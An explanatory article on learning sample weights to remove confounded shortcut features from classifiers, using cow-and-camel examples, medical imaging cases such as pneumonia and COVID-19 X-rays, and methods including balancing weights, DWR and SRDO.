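# Learning sample weights to remove confounded shortcuts from deep features

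## Confounding, shortcut features and sample weights

Sample reweighting makes some training examples count more than others when training a machine-learning model. Statisticians have long used reweighting to correct for samples that don't resemble the population they care about. Since about 2017, a group of methods called stable learning has applied it to classifiers that rely on features which predict the right answer only because of how the data were collected. These methods look for weights under which those features are no longer useful. The deep-learning versions fit the sample weights and the neural network together in one training run.

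### Cows on grass

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs where most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. The trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The beach example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports a commercial image tagger's results on three cow photographs. The tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for an animal on pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two photographs taken by the sea. These three photographs are only an illustration, and the paper's measurements concern camera-trap images of wild animals.

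Grass is correlated with the label "cow" because both depend on where the photographer took the picture. Pastures have both cows and grass, and deserts have both camels and sand. Place is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlated even though neither causes the other. The animal's shape is a stable feature, meaning that its relation to the label holds in every domain considered, because the person who labels the photographs looks at the animal. The background is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label in this collection but not reliably elsewhere. Different papers also call stable features causal, invariant or relevant, and shortcut features spurious, noisy or irrelevant.

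The source domain is the distribution of the labelled training data, and the target domain is the different distribution on which the model is used. A network first computes a vector of features from the image, called the representation, and a final layer turns that vector into a label. In *Deep Causal Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Moraffah, Shu and colleagues (2019) write the source distribution as $P$, the target distribution as $Q$ and the representation as $Z = h(X)$, where $X$ is the input. Like most of this literature, they assume covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes, $P(X) \neq Q(X)$, while the probability of the label given the input stays the same, $P(Y \mid X) = Q(Y \mid X)$. This is reasonable for the cows, because an image of a cow on sand has the label "cow" in both domains, even if such images are far more common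 in the target domain.

### Why ordinary training uses the background

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over the source data, with every example counting equally. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) justifies this on the grounds that, if training and test data come from the same distribution, the average loss of a fixed classifier on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss in use. The average loss does not reflect why a feature predicts the label, so the model learns to use any feature that lowers the loss on the source data.

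A small regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues illustrates this. Let $X_1$ be a random variable with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. $X_1$ is then a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is a consequence of it. Least squares on both variables gives $X_1$ the coefficient $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, these are about 0.09 and 0.91. The fitted rule relies almost entirely on $X_2$ because it predicts $Y$ more precisely, so the rule's error can grow without limit in a domain where something else sets the value of $X_2$.

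The cow case is harder to explain, because the shape carries all the information that the background does, and more. A learner with unlimited data and a flexible enough model should ignore the grass. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) report the general form of this objection, which is that covariate shift matters for fitting parameters only when the model is too simple to express the true relation, so one might just use a bigger model. They reply that a very complex model has a huge variance on a finite sample, so in practice one has to settle for intermediate complexity. In *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018) add a high-dimensional case. When there are many relevant features and few observations, a sparse regression drops some of the features, and the coefficients of the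 rest then depend on how those features correlate with the dropped ones. If these correlations change in the target domain, the predictions go wrong.

Deep networks learn shortcuts even where the stable feature is sufficient and easy to use. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) built an easy task from handwritten digits, in which a linear classifier could separate the two classes perfectly from the digit alone. They then added a "background colour" with two possible values, linked it to the label in training and reversed the link at test time. As they strengthened the link in training, test accuracy fell for the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. They trace the failure to two kinds of skew that the correlation produces in the data, one geometric and one statistical,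 and show that in such easy tasks the classifiers do not use the shortcut when both skews are absent. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network first fits a shortcut that is frequent in the data and gives a stronger signal than the stable feature, and it tends to ignore the stable feature early in training.

A held-out test set from the source domain cannot reveal that a network relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut and the intended rule score equally well there. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy experiment in which stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the training images and moons in the other two corners. A small network did very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because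 it had learned location instead of shape. Geirhos and colleagues also doubt that larger datasets solve the problem, since large real-world datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

### Two ancestors of learned weights

A sample weight is a non-negative number that multiplies one training sample's loss. Counting each sample in proportion to its weight gives a weighted distribution, in which some kinds of example are rarer than in the original training data and others are more common. The aim is to find weights for the pasture-heavy collection under which grass no longer helps predict the label, without collecting new photographs.

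The older idea is importance weighting, which Sugiyama and colleagues credit to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. Each sample gets the ratio of the target density to the source density at its input, $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. If cows on sand make up 5% of the source photographs and 25% of the target photographs, each one in the source counts five times. Under covariate shift the correction is exact on average, as one line of algebra shows:

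$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right] = \iint \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\,p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x,y)].$$

Here $\ell(x,y)$ is the classifier's loss on one example. The source density cancels, and since $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both domains, the result is the expected loss on the target.

In practice, the ratio is hard to work with. Kimura and Hino note that the weighted estimate is numerically unstable in small samples, and that estimates of the ratio get much worse when the two distributions are far apart. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) observes that much of the existing theory assumes the ratio either has a fixed upper bound or is known exactly. A more basic obstacle is that computing $q(x)$ requires at least unlabelled examples from the target domain. Xu, Zhang and colleagues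 (2021) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* that the technique does not apply directly when the target is unknown during training, which is usually the case for classifiers released for general use.

An idea from causal inference does not need the target. Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a drug recovered more often, but also that they were younger. Comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of age. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2021) describes the remedy as comparing "like with like", which means weighting the patients so that the treated and untreated groups match in age and every other recorded characteristic, or covariate. The classical weight for a treated patient is one divided by the propensity score, the probability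 that a patient with those characteristics gets the treatment. If few elderly patients took the drug, each one who did gets a large weight to represent the many who did not. Inverse propensity weights are the only ones that make the treated group match the whole population in the average of every bounded function of the covariates.

There are two ways to find such weights. The first is to model the propensity score and invert it, which magnifies small errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the example of two patients who each had a 5% chance of treatment. If the model estimates 1% for one and 9% for the other, the first gets nine times the weight of the second. The second way is to search directly for weights that make the groups match in the sample, with a penalty on weights that vary too much. *A Weighting Framework for Clusters as Confounders in Observational Studies* (2026) explains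 that this direct search amounts to fitting a propensity model under a slightly different loss. Both methods depend on overlap, since no weight can create an elderly patient who took the drug if the sample has none. For a classifier, overlap means that every combination of feature values has positive probability in the training distribution, including cows on sand.

*Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2018) brought this approach from medicine to classification. It treats a feature of the image as if it were the drug. If the feature is grass, photographs with grass are the treated group and photographs without it are the untreated group. The label is the outcome, and all the other features are the characteristics to balance. Each feature is used as the treatment in turn, because nobody knows in advance which features are stable. With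 thousands of features, a separate set of weights for each would be unmanageable, so the method looks for a single set that balances all the comparisons as well as possible.

The older weighting methods are still in use, sometimes together. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026), which deals with image generators, generalises an earlier method from inverse-probability weights to a density ratio for an arbitrary target.

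### Independent of each other, not of the label

The usual methods weight the samples to make the features independent of each other, not of the label. If every feature were independent of the label, even shape would no longer predict "cow", and a classifier would have nothing to learn from. The methods choose the weights from the features alone, so the probability of the label given all the features does not change.

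An invented collection of 1,000 photographs shows the effect. Let the labellers make a mistake in one photograph out of ten, whatever the background.

| Shape | Background | Photographs | Weight of each | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | grass | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| cow | sand | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| camel | grass | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| camel | sand | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |

Before weighting, 410 of the 500 photographs on grass (82%) are labelled "cow", against 18% of those on sand, so the background is a good predictor of the label. After weighting, cow shapes and camel shapes are equally common on grass and on sand, and the share labelled "cow" is 50% on both, so the background no longer predicts the label. A cow-shaped animal is still labelled "cow" 90% of the time.

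In *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) give the example of water being correlated with the label "dog" because it is correlated with the visual features of dogs. Their method relies on the fact that removing the correlation between water and those features also removes the correlation between water and the label. Since they have no extra information about which features are relevant, they make all features independent of one another, which they call the conservative course. This includes pairs of stable features, such as ears and muzzle, whose association does no harm, so the weights must remove more dependence than the problem requires. Methods also differ in whether they only decorrelate features, which removes linear association, or make them independent, which removes every statistical dependence.

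The argument relies on an assumption, stated by Kuang and colleagues, that once the stable features are known, the shortcut features give no further information about the label in any domain. Place may affect the label only through the kinds of animal found there. If labellers tended to write "cow" on anything standing in a meadow, grass would still predict the label in the weighted data. The consequence $X_2$ in the regression above also violates the assumption, because it carries information about $Y$ that $X_1$ lacks.

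### From logistic regression to deep networks

Other remedies need more information about the training data. Invariant risk minimisation (Arjovsky et al.) looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in several training environments, such as two countries where 80% and 90% of the cows stand on grass. It works only if the shortcut's strength differs between environments, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses for text classifiers. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also computes sample weights, but it uses a validation set annotated with each example's combination of label and shortcut. Stable learning in its basic form needs neither multiple environments nor an annotated validation set.

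The method Shen and colleagues first posted in 2017 fits balancing weights and a logistic regression together on binary features. In 2018, Kuang and colleagues introduced Deep Global Balancing Regression (DGBR), which adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, so that the balancing is done in fewer dimensions. In 2019, Moraffah and colleagues used balancing weights with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in a method called DCDAN. They describe the reweighted source data as a virtual target domain. StableNet, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, replaced the comparison of treated and untreated groups with a direct measure of dependence between features. The measure uses random Fourier features, randomly drawn cosine functions that also detect non-linear dependence. *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022) summarizes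 most of this work as two steps, learning weights that decorrelate the features and then training on the weighted data.

In a deep network, learning the sample weights and training the model interfere with each other. Logistic regression uses fixed features, so weights that balance them once continue to balance them. A network's representation changes with every update, so weights that suited the old features may not suit the new ones, and the new features depend in turn on the weights. The question is whether learning the weights together with the representation can keep a predictor from the source domain accurate on a target domain not used in training.

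## Recognising a shortcut that weights could remove

Sample weights can remove a shortcut if a confounder links it to the label in the source domain and some training examples go against that link, like the cows on sand. A researcher can check both conditions before training a classifier if someone recorded where each example came from. The best-documented cases come from medical imaging, where researchers often know which hospital or machine produced an image.

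### Hospitals, repositories and scanners

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a hospital system in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

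A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test images. The trained network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore came mainly from losing the easy comparison between hospitals, which raised the pooled figure but disappears when all the patients come from one place, rather than from the network getting worse at reading lungs.

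To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
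| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Training on the balanced set gave the worst result on the familiar hospitals and the best in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the results there are imprecise, and the confidence intervals of the best and worst overlap. Still, this is close to a direct test of weighting, because leaving out patients until the hospital no longer predicts the disease has much the same effect as giving them smaller weights.

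In the data behind many early COVID-19 detectors, an image's source completely determined its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical data set from 408 positive X-rays, which others had gathered from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They assembled a second data set from two Spanish repositories that covered the same region. Networks trained on either set had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from their own sources, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other set. When the researchers swapped the small left and right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half.

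They also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets, so a classifier that used either one might do well on both without detecting the disease.

The links are usually weaker than this. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) measured how weak they can be and still do harm. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. Clinicians had scanned 295 people, about half of them with peripheral artery disease, each with one of two devices of the same model. Both devices had imaged similar numbers of patients and healthy volunteers. Bender and colleagues then selected training sets with different degrees of correlation between device and diagnosis, measured by the phi coefficient,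 which is 0 for no association and 1 or −1 for a perfect one.

Classifiers were already biased when the correlation (phi) between device and diagnosis was 0.25. With equal numbers of patients and healthy people, and of scans from each device, that means 62.5% of one device's scans came from patients, compared with 37.5% of the other's. The device was much easier to recognise than the disease. A network told the devices apart with an AUC of 1.0, even after the team had corrected the visible artefacts, while the AUC for the diagnosis was about 0.77. The devices were different versions of the same model, so two identical devices might be harder to tell apart.

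Bender and colleagues distinguish a confounder's detectability (whether a network can recognise it in the image) from its utility (whether it helps to predict the label). Correcting artefacts aims to reduce detectability, whereas sample weights reduce utility without changing the image. When the team discarded samples until phi was 0, the classifiers treated both devices alike, although the early layers of the network still carried information about the device.

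### Where the link comes from

Different causes can produce the same correlation between scanner and disease in a table, but the remedy depends on the cause. Weights computed from the inputs alone do not change $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the label given the input, so they can be enough only if that probability is the same in the target domain. Whether it is the same depends on which of three causal structures produced the correlation.

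Stable learning assumes that a confounder links the stable and shortcut features, as place links animal and background, and that the label depends only on the stable features. The probability of the label given the input then stays the same under the shift, so weights computed from the inputs can be enough. Kuang and colleagues also allow the stable features to influence the shortcut features directly, or the reverse, because the shortcut features still have no direct effect on the label.

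Weighting samples to make features independent does not remove the shortcut if the confounder also influences the label directly. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of predicting from a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. Book reviews may be more positive than others, and people who buy books may also be more likely to click "helpful". Positive wording then predicts votes even between two reviews of equal quality, and would still do so if the weights made it independent of the rest of the text.

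In many medical problems the arrow runs the other way, and the label causes the features. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, describe a structure in which a hidden confounder influences both the label and some other factor, and both of these shape the input. Only the distribution of the confounder differs between domains. Suppose that severely ill patients have pneumonia more often and also get portable scans more often, because they cannot travel to the radiology department. Pneumonia causes a shadow on the lung, and the portable scanner leaves its own traces in the image. Write $s$ for the shadow and $v$ for the scanner's traces. If these are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, Bayes' rule gives

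$$p(y \mid s, v) \propto p(y)\,p(s \mid y)\,p(v \mid y).$$

Pneumonia looks the same at every hospital, so $p(s \mid y)$ is constant. But the share of pneumonia patients who get a portable scan, $p(v \mid y)$, depends on how ill a hospital's patients are, so the probability of the label given the whole image also varies between hospitals.

An invented set of 2,000 X-rays illustrates what weights would do here. Half the patients with portable scans have pneumonia, compared with 10% of those with fixed scans. A shadow appears in 80% of the patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it.

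| Scanner | Shadow | X-rays | With pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| portable | yes | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| portable | no | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| fixed | yes | 260 | 80 | 31% |
| fixed | no | 740 | 20 | 3% |

Weights can make shadows equally common on both scanners, but they cannot change the shares in the last column. If shadows appear in half of the weighted X-rays from each scanner, pneumonia makes up 50% of the weighted portable scans and 17% of the weighted fixed ones. The shadow and the scanner are then independent, but the scanner still predicts the disease. In a hospital where only 10% of the patients with portable scans had pneumonia, the 80% in the first row would fall to 31%, and a classifier that had learned the source figures would raise many false alarms.

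Weights for this structure must depend on both the label and the shortcut, so the shortcut has to be recorded. Jiang and Veitch work without this record but require data from several source domains. They prove that, given the label, the part of the input that the shortcut factor affects is independent of the part it does not affect. Stable learning instead makes all features independent without conditioning on the label. This is the wrong aim when two features both reflect the disease, because they should occur together more often than chance.

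A link can also arise without any common cause, through the way someone selected the samples. Veitch and colleagues imagine a collection of films with at least 100 reviews each. If only excellent horror films attract that many reviews, while most romantic comedies do, then horror films in the collection have better ratings than horror films in general. Let $A$ be the event that a sample enters the collection. Then

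$$p(y \mid x, A) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(A \mid x, y)}{P(A \mid x)}.$$

If selection depends on the features alone, the fraction equals 1 and the probability of the label given the input is unchanged. For example, if a photographer prefers cows on grass and somebody labels the pictures afterwards, input-based weights could in principle repair any damage. If selection depends on the label and the shortcut together, the fraction varies with $y$, and input-based weights do not suffice. The COVID-19 data sets are examples of this second case, because their makers took positive and negative images from different places. The five sets of patients that Zech and colleagues drew by hospital and diagnosis are also examples.

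All of this matters less when the stable features determine the label. If every image of a cow has the label "cow", the probability of the label is 0 or 1 for each image, and neither a confounder nor selection can change it. Photographs of animals come close to this. Pneumonia and artery disease are far from it, since networks reached AUCs of only about 0.73 to 0.81 on them when the hospital or device did not help predict the label. Success with input-based weights on clear photographs is therefore weak evidence that they would work on ambiguous scans.

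Veitch and colleagues tested whether the direction of causation matters in practice, using penalties on the predictions instead of weights. They trained a language model on Amazon reviews in which they had linked the label to the review's sentiment. One penalty made the predictions independent of sentiment overall, and the other made them independent among reviews with the same label. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews and measured how much the predictions changed. When the label was the product's category, which influences what reviewers write, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than training with no penalty, while the within-label penalty made it less sensitive. When the label was the number of helpful votes, which readers cast after reading the text, the overall penalty gave the better results in new domains.

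### Checking the assumptions

Methods that compute weights from the inputs assume that the probability of the label given the input is the same in every domain, that no unobserved variable influences both the features and the label, and that the training data have overlap. Kuang and colleagues state all three as conditions, and their proof of stable prediction depends on them. Source data cannot fully confirm the first two, but a few simple checks expose clear violations.

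The first step is to cross-tabulate the suspected shortcut with the label. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, give the counts for PadChest, a large Spanish collection of X-rays from two makes of scanner. In the training set, 8.7% of images from one make and 9.3% from the other are positive for an enlarged heart, so the scanner is almost useless as a shortcut. For a collapsed lung, 29 of 34,683 images from the first make are positive and 219 of 34,439 from the second, a rate more than seven times as high. The same scanners can thus offer a shortcut for one disease and none for another. Checking for equal numbers of sick and healthy patients overall would not reveal this, as Bender and colleagues point out, because the shortcut depends on the joint distribution of the label and the confounder.

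Wrong labels can make a table of this kind misleading. Pedersen and colleagues also studied chest drains, the tubes used to treat a collapsed lung, and relied on automatic labels for the drains in patients without the disease. Three of the five images they inspected by eye were labelled "no drain" but showed a drain.

A skewed table shows that the shortcut would help prediction, but not which of the causal structures produced the skew. Repeating the count among samples that agree on the stable features tests the assumption more directly. If X-rays with the same lung findings have different rates of the label on different scanners, the scanner carries information about the label that the lungs do not, and input-based weights will not remove it. Chest drains fail this check because they are a consequence of the diagnosis, not because of confounding. Zech and colleagues note that a network that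 relies on common medical practice of this sort may even do well in other hospitals but be of little use to a doctor, who wants to find the patients not yet treated.

The rules for assigning labels also need checking. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser rule than the other two hospitals used. Identical lungs could therefore get different labels, and weighting the images cannot correct that. DeGrave and colleagues took some of their COVID-19 labels from laboratory tests, so some X-rays labelled positive might have looked normal. They relabelled one data set so that an image was positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Performance still dropped between data sets, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to explain the drop.

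A researcher can check for a suspected confounder, such as hospital, ward or scanner, by training a small classifier to predict it from the representation. If the classifier does no better than chance on new images, the main network probably has little information about the confounder to exploit. Success is harder to interpret, because *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) argues that shortcut learning requires a feature to be present in the representation, but its presence doesn't prove that the network uses it. The classifier is also almost certain to succeed on medical images. Zech and colleagues identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images, and most regions of an image were enough on their own.

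It also helps to check how well the suspected confounder alone predicts the label, as Zech and colleagues did with the hospital. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined models that infer a tumour's molecular properties from tissue images, and found strong dependencies in the training data between these properties and other clinical features. According to ICT&health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts*, the models reached slightly above 80% accuracy for certain properties, while the tumour's grade alone, which pathologists assess routinely, gave about 75%. Accuracy fell substantially within groups of similar patients.

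None of this finds a confounder that nobody suspects. At Mount Sinai, a network separated X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only by looking through the images that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one of them stored its pictures with inverted colours. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to remove the known differences between sources of COVID-19 X-rays, including patients' ages, image processing and the area around the lungs. The networks still learned to use differences between the sources.

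Overlap is the easiest condition to check, because it only requires counting empty cells in a table. Kuang and colleagues call it a strong assumption, since it requires every combination of feature values to occur. Ten binary features have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion, so most cells are empty in any real data set. They calculate that with ten features and 100 missing combinations, even after weighting, the share of samples that have one feature can differ by up to 0.12 between samples with and without another. If half are missing, the difference can reach 1, its maximum.

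For a single named shortcut, the count is manageable and can sometimes settle whether weights could remove it. The first COVID-19 data set had no positive images from NIH and no negative images from the other source. Wang, Wu and Xing (2018), in *Removing Confounding Factors Associated Weights in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a method against confounding on brain scans in which all healthy brains came from magnetic resonance angiography and all tumours from computed tomography. They acknowledged that the type of scan was a confounder and that high accuracy on such data might mean little for practical use.

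Weighting is possible when cells are nearly empty, but it reduces the effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted samples that would give a similar variance. To give both makes of scanner in PadChest the same rate of collapsed lungs, each of the 29 positive images from the first make would have to count about 4.3 times, and each of the 219 from the second about 0.56 times. The effective sample size would fall from 248 positive images to about 102, and any peculiarities of those 29 patients would count more than fourfold. Where cells are completely empty, the only remedy is to collect other data. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and Janizek advise having every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

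## Computing weights for a fixed set of features

If a dataset records the shortcut, as PadChest records the make of scanner, simple counting gives the weights. Stable learning works without that record. An optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise an objective, which measures how strongly the weighted features depend on each other and is zero when they are independent. Several objectives have been proposed, and they differ in the kinds of dependence they detect and in how much computation and data they need. They are easiest to compare when the features are fixed, like the columns of a table or the output of a trained network.

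The invented collection of 1,000 cow and camel photographs is a convenient test. Let $S$ be 1 for a cow shape and 0 for a camel shape, and let $V$ be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The collection has 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass, so $S$ and $V$ agree in 900 photographs. One label in ten is wrong.

If the two features were independent, each combination would be as frequent as the product of their separate frequencies. The weights that achieve this are

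$$w(s,v)=\frac{P(s)\,P(v)}{P(s,v)}.$$

Each feature equals 1 in half of the photographs, so the numerator is always 0.25. The weight is 0.25/0.45 = 0.556 for the common combinations and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for the rare ones. These are the weights that made the background useless for predicting the label and left the shape as informative as before, so a good objective should produce them or others with the same effect.

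### Balancing each feature in turn

DGBR uses each feature in turn as the treatment. For $p$ binary features, with $x_{ij}$ the value of feature $j$ in sample $i$ and $x_{i,-j}$ the values of all the others, the balancing loss of Kuang and colleagues is

$$L_{\text{bal}}(w)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left\|\frac{\sum_i w_i x_{ij}\,x_{i,-j}}{\sum_i w_i x_{ij}}-\frac{\sum_i w_i(1-x_{ij})\,x_{i,-j}}{\sum_i w_i(1-x_{ij})}\right\|_2^2 .$$

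The first fraction is the weighted average of the other features among samples that have feature $j$, and the second is the same average among samples that lack it. If $V$ is the treatment, cow shapes make up 90% of the photographs on grass and 10% of those on sand, so the difference is 0.8 and its square is 0.64. Using $S$ as the treatment also gives 0.64, so the loss without weights is 1.28. The loss falls to 0.32 when each rare photograph has a weight of 3 and each common one a weight of 0.78, and to zero when these weights are 5 and 0.556.

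The loss compares only averages (first moments), one feature at a time, so it can be zero when three features depend on each other jointly. For example, two independent features $A$ and $B$ might each be present in half of the samples, with a third feature $C$ that nine times out of ten is present exactly when $A$ and $B$ differ. Samples with $A$ and samples without it then have the same share of $B$ and the same share of $C$, and the other comparisons balance too, so the loss is zero without any weighting. If the label depends on whether $A$ and $B$ differ, $C$ is still a strong shortcut. Kuang and colleagues point out that products of features can be added to the list, which would expose this dependence, but the number of pairwise products grows quickly, from 45 for ten features to 124,750 for 500.

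They also prove that, with enough data and full overlap, weights of $1/P(x)$ bring the loss to zero, where $P(x)$ is the frequency of a sample's whole combination of features. In the photographs these weights are 2.22 and 20, and dividing by their average of 4 gives 0.556 and 5, the same as the product formula. The two agree only because each feature is present in half of the photographs. If grass appeared in only 1% of them, independently of the animal's shape, there would be nothing to correct, and the product formula would give every photograph a weight of 1. Dividing $1/P(x)$ by its average would instead give each photograph with grass a weight of 50, because these weights make all combinations equally common.

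### Removing covariance

The balancing loss needs samples that either have a feature or lack it, which makes no sense for the continuous features of most networks. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, use covariances instead. Their method, Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR), minimises

$$L_{\text{cov}}(w)=\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\left(\frac1n\sum_i w_i x_{ij}x_{ik}-\frac1n\sum_i w_i x_{ij}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i w_i x_{ik}\right)^2$$

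over weights that sum to the number of samples $n$. For the photographs, the term in brackets is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 without weights and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 with weights of 0.556 and 5.

Starting with every weight at 1, gradient descent reaches these values. Increasing the weight of a photograph whose shape and background don't match lowers the covariance. The weights must sum to 1,000, so a step that lowers the weight of each of the 900 common photographs by 0.01 raises the weight of each of the 100 rare ones by 0.09. By the end, the common weights have fallen by 0.444 and the rare ones have risen by 4.

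Kuang and colleagues were addressing a failure of linear regression that can occur when the outcome depends on the stable features partly through a curved term $g(S)$ that the linear model leaves out. If a shortcut is correlated with $g(S)$, it receives a nonzero least-squares coefficient that compensates for the missing term, even though the shortcut itself has no effect on the outcome. The prediction then goes wrong wherever that correlation changes. Making the features independent would prevent this, but the objective removes only their covariance.

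### A dependence that covariance does not detect

Let $S$ be symmetric around zero and let $V=S^2$. Then $V$ is completely determined by $S$, yet

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,V)=\mathbb{E}[S^3]-\mathbb{E}[S]\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]=0,$$

because positive and negative values cancel. DWR's objective is already zero when all the weights equal 1, so it leaves the data as they are.

No weights could help in this extreme case, because some combinations of $S$ and $V$ never occur. An example with a slightly looser link shows the problem better. It has 900 patients, 300 each with a blood value that is too low ($S=-1$), normal ($S=0$) or too high ($S=1$). $V$ is 1 if the patient had a second test and 0 otherwise. Doctors usually order this test when the value is abnormal, so $V = S^2$ for 90% of each group. The probability of disease is 0.9 if the value is abnormal and 0.1 if it is normal.

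The covariance of $S$ and $V$ is still zero. But 86% of the patients with a second test have the disease, compared with 25% of those without one, which makes the second test a strong shortcut. A linear classifier would rely on it entirely, because the disease is equally common at low and high values of $S$, so $S$ has no linear relation to the label. In a hospital where every patient has two blood tests, that classifier would predict disease for everyone.

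The product formula does remove the shortcut. It gives a weight of 0.70 to abnormal values with a second test, 3.67 to abnormal values without one, 6.33 to normal values with one and 0.41 to normal values without one. With these weights, the disease rate is 63% whether or not there was a second test. A linear classifier then has nothing left to use, so the model also needs to be able to represent the curved effect of $S$, for example with $S^2$ as an extra input.

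Adding $S^2$ to the list of features would also let DWR detect the problem, because the covariance of $S^2$ and $V$ is 0.18. In general, two bounded features $X$ and $Z$ are independent when $\mathbb{E}[X^aZ^b]=\mathbb{E}[X^a]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^b]$ for all positive integers $a$ and $b$. Kuang and colleagues start from this condition, which no finite computation can check in full. They keep only the case $a=b=1$ and suggest adding higher powers where the analyst sees a need.

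### Learning the density ratio with a classifier

Shen, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, estimate the product formula itself. Their method, the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO), first builds an artificial data set of the same size as the real one. It fills each column of a new row with a random draw from the same column of the real data, so a new row might combine the shape from one photograph with the background from another. The columns keep their own distributions but lose all connection with each other. A classifier then learns to distinguish the artificial rows, marked $Z=1$, from the real ones, marked $Z=0$. The weight of a real sample is

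$$w(x)=\frac{p(Z=1\mid x)}{p(Z=0\mid x)},$$

divided by the average of all the weights.

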